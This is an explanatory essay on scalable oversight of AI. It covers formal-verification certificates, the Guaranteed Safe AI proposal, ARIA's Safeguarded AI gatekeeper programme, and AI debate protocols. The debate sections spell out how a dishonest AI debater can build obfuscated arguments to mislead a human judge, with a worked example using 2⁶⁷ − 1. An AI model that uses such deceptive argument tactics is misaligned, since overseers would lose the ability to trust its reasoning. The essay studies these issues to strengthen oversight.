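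A sorting specification works if it requires the output to be in ascending order and to contain each number exactly as often as the input does. Only one list meets both conditions, because the smallest number has to come first, then the smallest of those left, and so on. For [3, 1, 3, 2], that list is [1, 2, 3, 3].

Nobody had to understand how the program sorts or why the proof works. The person who wrote the specification had to know what sorting is and imagine how a program could meet the requirements without sorting. Running each bad program once on [3, 1, 3, 2] would also have exposed it. The Liquid Tensor team's files of examples tested their definitions in much the same way.

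Even the repaired specification covers only the list that the program returns. A program that tries every possible order until it finds the right one also passes, even though 20 different numbers have about 2.4 billion billion orders. So does a program that sorts the list correctly and sends a copy to a stranger. People who use the program need to know that the proof doesn't rule out either problem.

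For this one program, the certificate settles how it will behave next time, because the proof covers every possible list. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes replacing a system that nobody understands with a program that has such a proof. An automated tool analyzed a neural network that had learned to add, and wrote a Python program to do the same job. A proof in the verification language Dafny then showed that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those that the network never saw in training. Tegmark calls this a toy example, and its specification is unusually easy because everyone agrees on what addition is.

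### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make the most developed case for relying on certificates. They think tests can't provide enough assurance for powerful AI systems. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a reliable upper limit on the chance that it doesn't. The AI system can remain a black box.

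For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the car's other components, the road, the weather and the possible behaviour of other drivers. The specification would be a list of rules ranked by importance. While the car is moving, a monitor would check that conditions still match the model. If they didn't, a simpler backup system would take over, because switching the controller off on a motorway isn't safe.

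Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. World models range from none at all, through simulators nobody can interpret, to models that experts have audited and models derived from the laws of physics. The weakest specifications rely on human judges' intuitions, and the strongest would encode everything people might want in any situation.

The top level of the scale for verifiers is a proof short enough for people to read and understand. But Dalrymple and colleagues say in a footnote that a formal proof doesn't have to meet this standard. Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, and a proof checker can consist of a few hundred lines of code. People therefore need to understand the checker, but not the AI system or the proof.

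People still need some understanding, because somebody has to judge the world model and the specification. Andrew Dickson doubts that anyone can write an adequate world model for the most serious dangers. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, he gives the example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to guarantee that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail, but they had no proof that it would land. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions to software, so perfect code would still leave about four-fifths of the risk.

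Biology is harder still. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a system that verifies that the risk from a DNA sequence stays below a set limit. Dickson argues that for a new virus this would require simulating the 36 trillion cells of a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says such a model would take something "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

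A commenter on Dickson's post replied that much of the proposal is more modest. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and proving that a machine won't make the sequences on a list doesn't require simulating a body. This is a good answer, and such machines would be useful. But the list is then the specification, and it won't include a pathogen nobody has thought of.

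Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The guarantee can also allow for errors in the model. Suppose a proof shows that a system is safe as long as the model is right, and the model has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong at each step. The system then has at least a 90 per cent chance of being safe over 1,000 steps, but this lower bound falls to 37 per cent over 10,000 steps. The calculation also needs a trustworthy estimate of how often the model is wrong, which may be as hard to get as a good model.

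They also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, whereas a guarantee has to cover every plan. People may also be unable to audit the AI system's model of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate. They suggest that the world model could instead list everything a person might do, and the verifier could check each possibility. That is safer, but it may rule out many useful actions.

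Another reader, a supporter of formal methods who replied to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, accepted most of Dickson's specific points but expected AI systems to become much better at mathematics and attackers to become much more powerful. The forecast about mathematics has come true. Better provers make the verifier easier to build, but they help much less with the world model.

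Since 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run a programme based on these ideas, called Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its first director. The programme was meant to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade governments and companies to let powerful AI act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved so quickly that there was little point in funding a team to train specialised ones. ARIA redirected the £18 million it had set aside for that team to tools for writing and checking specifications and proofs.

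By May 2026 the programme had a new director, Nora Ammann. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme ends in 2027 and now focuses first on cybersecurity. Dalrymple had suggested a formally verified firewall as a demonstration.

Software suits the approach better than biology because people wrote the rules that software follows. In an earlier American programme, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into some verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

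Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". ARIA is therefore funding tools that show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. For the first sorting specification, such a tool could have shown the overseer an empty list to accept or reject.

### Debate between AI systems

Many tasks have no formal statement. Nobody can state in Lean that a medical treatment is wise, or that the summary at the start of a proof describes it fairly. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems argue about such questions in short statements, and that a person then judge which one gave the most true and useful information.

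*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate about a large piece of software might go. One system writes the code, and the other claims that a certain function gives a wrong result. The first system defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second objects to a step that uses a library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the installed version is different. The judge then only has to look up which version is installed, without needing to understand the code.

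Debate can greatly reduce how much of an argument a judge has to check. If an argument has a million steps and the critic can always say which half contains a mistake, 20 rounds of halving narrow the dispute to a single step. In their original proposal, Irving and colleagues proved that, in an idealised debate, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle questions that need far more computation than the judge can do. But the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest critic can always find the mistake.

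Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that when people debated physics questions under similar rules in 2020, dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. One trick was to make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it had meant. For AI debaters, the remedy is to save a copy of the system when it makes a statement, so that the opponent can later question a copy that doesn't know how the debate continued.

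One problem remained, which Barnes and Christiano call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that contains a fatal mistake without knowing where the mistake is. The debater looks for a claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if it is wrong. They argue for this claim, build on it, and repeat. If the answer is wrong, the chance that ten such claims are all true is only about one in a thousand, so the debater almost certainly has a false claim to build on. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but may not be able to say why.

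The trick would have worked on 2⁶⁷ − 1 before Cole factorised it. A composite number always has a prime factor no larger than its square root, here about 12.1 billion. A debater who insisted that 2⁶⁷ − 1 was prime could have divided the possible factors up to that limit into a thousand equal ranges and claimed that none of them contained a factor. The claim about the 16th range is false, but an honest opponent who relied on Lucas's calculations would have known only that one of the claims was false, not which one. A judge who checked one at random would almost certainly have found nothing wrong.

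Barnes and Christiano use a similar example but don't think it would fool a judge for long, because an honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. They were more worried by the physics debates, where honest arguments were also long and a dishonest opponent could always say there must be a mistake somewhere. Judges often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater on a single step. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can rely only on arguments that are short enough to search for a mistake or robust enough to survive a few.

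They partly blame the way experts know things. An expert may reach an answer quickly by using concepts and intuitions that a layperson doesn't have. If the same argument is rewritten in steps that a layperson can check, it may become so long that even the expert can't find a mistake in it. Overseers therefore have a good reason to learn some of the experts' concepts, so that they can judge the short argument.

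### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a debate in which the critic doesn't have to find the mistake. The prover, Alice, divides her claim into smaller claims. The estimator, Bob, states how likely each is to be true and how they depend on one another. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat these steps with the claim she picked until they reach one that a person can judge directly. After the start of the debate, Alice is rewarded only if Bob's next estimates, or the person's judgement at the end, differ from his earlier estimate in the direction she predicted.

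Suppose Alice claims that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime because none of ten ranges contains a factor. Bob trusts the test that shows the number is composite, but he has no idea which range contains the factor. He gives each of her ten claims a 90 per cent chance of being true, but he also holds that exactly one is false, so he gives her conclusion no chance of being true. Alice can't exploit his uncertainty unless she knows which range contains the factor. If she picks a range and divides it into ten again, Bob gives each smaller range a 99 per cent chance of containing no factor, which is consistent with his earlier estimate.

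Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can win against any Bob if she can answer all the smaller claims correctly and her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of those claims can't change the conclusion much. The method may therefore reject a true conclusion that has only unstable arguments behind it. They also prove that for every dishonest Alice, even one whose argument is unstable, there is a Bob who can use a comparable amount of computation to stop her from profiting on average.

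Suppose that 60 out of 90 studies support a drug. At least 15 of those 60 would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear. If each of the 60 has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4 per cent, even if the errors tend to occur together. A proof with 90 steps is much less stable, because one wrong step ruins it. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that the proof fails can be as high as 90 per cent.

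Long mathematical proofs are therefore a poor fit for this kind of debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that AI systems could supply Lean proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and debate the rest. This division would be sensible because Lean can check proofs that a single wrong step would invalidate, while debate is better for conclusions that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

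The theorem has other limitations. It assumes that the person's judgements at the end are right, so a mistake people make consistently would affect the whole debate. Alice can make only a few claims at each level, because each additional claim multiplies the limit on Bob's work by about eight. The proof that a suitable Bob exists uses a procedure nobody could run, since each step requires the correct answers, and it doesn't guarantee that training will produce him. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that standard training methods will, and call for experiments.

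An earlier version of the paper's main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three coauthors found the error and corrected the definition. Formalizing the proof might have shown that the old argument didn't work, but people would still have had to decide which definition of stability was right for overseeing AI.

### How much does the overseer have to understand?

In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the AI researcher Sam Bowman hopes that every answer people rely on can be traced to a context in which a person "fully understood why that answer is correct". Dalrymple and colleagues require much less. They say that people need to understand only the checker's code, not the proof. In the debate about software, the judge understands the point that decides the debate and perhaps nothing else about the program.

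Reading the proof helps an overseer notice a wrong statement. For example, the counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem contains a zero, and the proof about the first sorting program never uses the input. But overseers can find such problems without understanding a difficult proof. A program can report which assumptions a proof doesn't use, and a few test cases would have exposed every bad sorting program in the table.

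Understanding the proof is more useful for judging what else a result implies. A mathematician who understands a new method may see that it also solves a problem the overseer would rather keep unsolved, such as factoring an RSA number. This may not be apparent from the formal statement. Other AI systems could search for such consequences, but the overseer would have to decide whether to believe them when they reported none.

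Certifying or understanding one proof tells people little about the AI prover's next output. To rely on that output, they would have to understand the prover itself or check each output before it takes effect. Checking works well for theorems, because a wrong proof does no harm while it is being checked, but less well for a self-driving car, which has to act before anyone can verify a new plan.

Park bases his case for human understanding on what happens after a disaster. When a bridge collapses, he says, the certificate may well have been valid, and investigators have to ask what the model left out. He writes that "no system can be the sole auditor of its own presuppositions." He proposes public offices of mathematical assurance, funded by governments rather than AI companies, where mathematicians would examine machine-generated reasoning in areas such as medicine and finance. He compares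 them to air-safety investigators.

This is a strong argument for understanding the model and the specification, but a weaker one for understanding the proof, because a valid proof from a bad model misleads someone who follows every step as much as someone who only runs the checker. Park's position on this point is closer to that of Dalrymple and colleagues than it seems, since they also want outsiders and regulators to be able to challenge the assumptions.

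There is therefore a good case for relying on certificates when a short statement covers everything people need from the result. Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis does this, and so does the repaired sorting specification for anyone who cares only about the returned list. The case is much weaker for a medical treatment or a DNA sequence, because people can't write down everything that matters, and reading a longer proof wouldn't solve that problem.

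But another of Park's arguments is harder to answer. He thinks people learn to audit assumptions by doing mathematics for its own sake, and that nobody can teach auditing as a separate skill. If so, a generation that left all proofs to AI would eventually be unable to judge the statements too. His only evidence is his experience of how mathematicians learn, and a training course in writing specifications might work. The experts who vetted mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis had presumably learned what it meant by studying proofs about the zeta function, though they didn't need Alpöge's proof to vet it.
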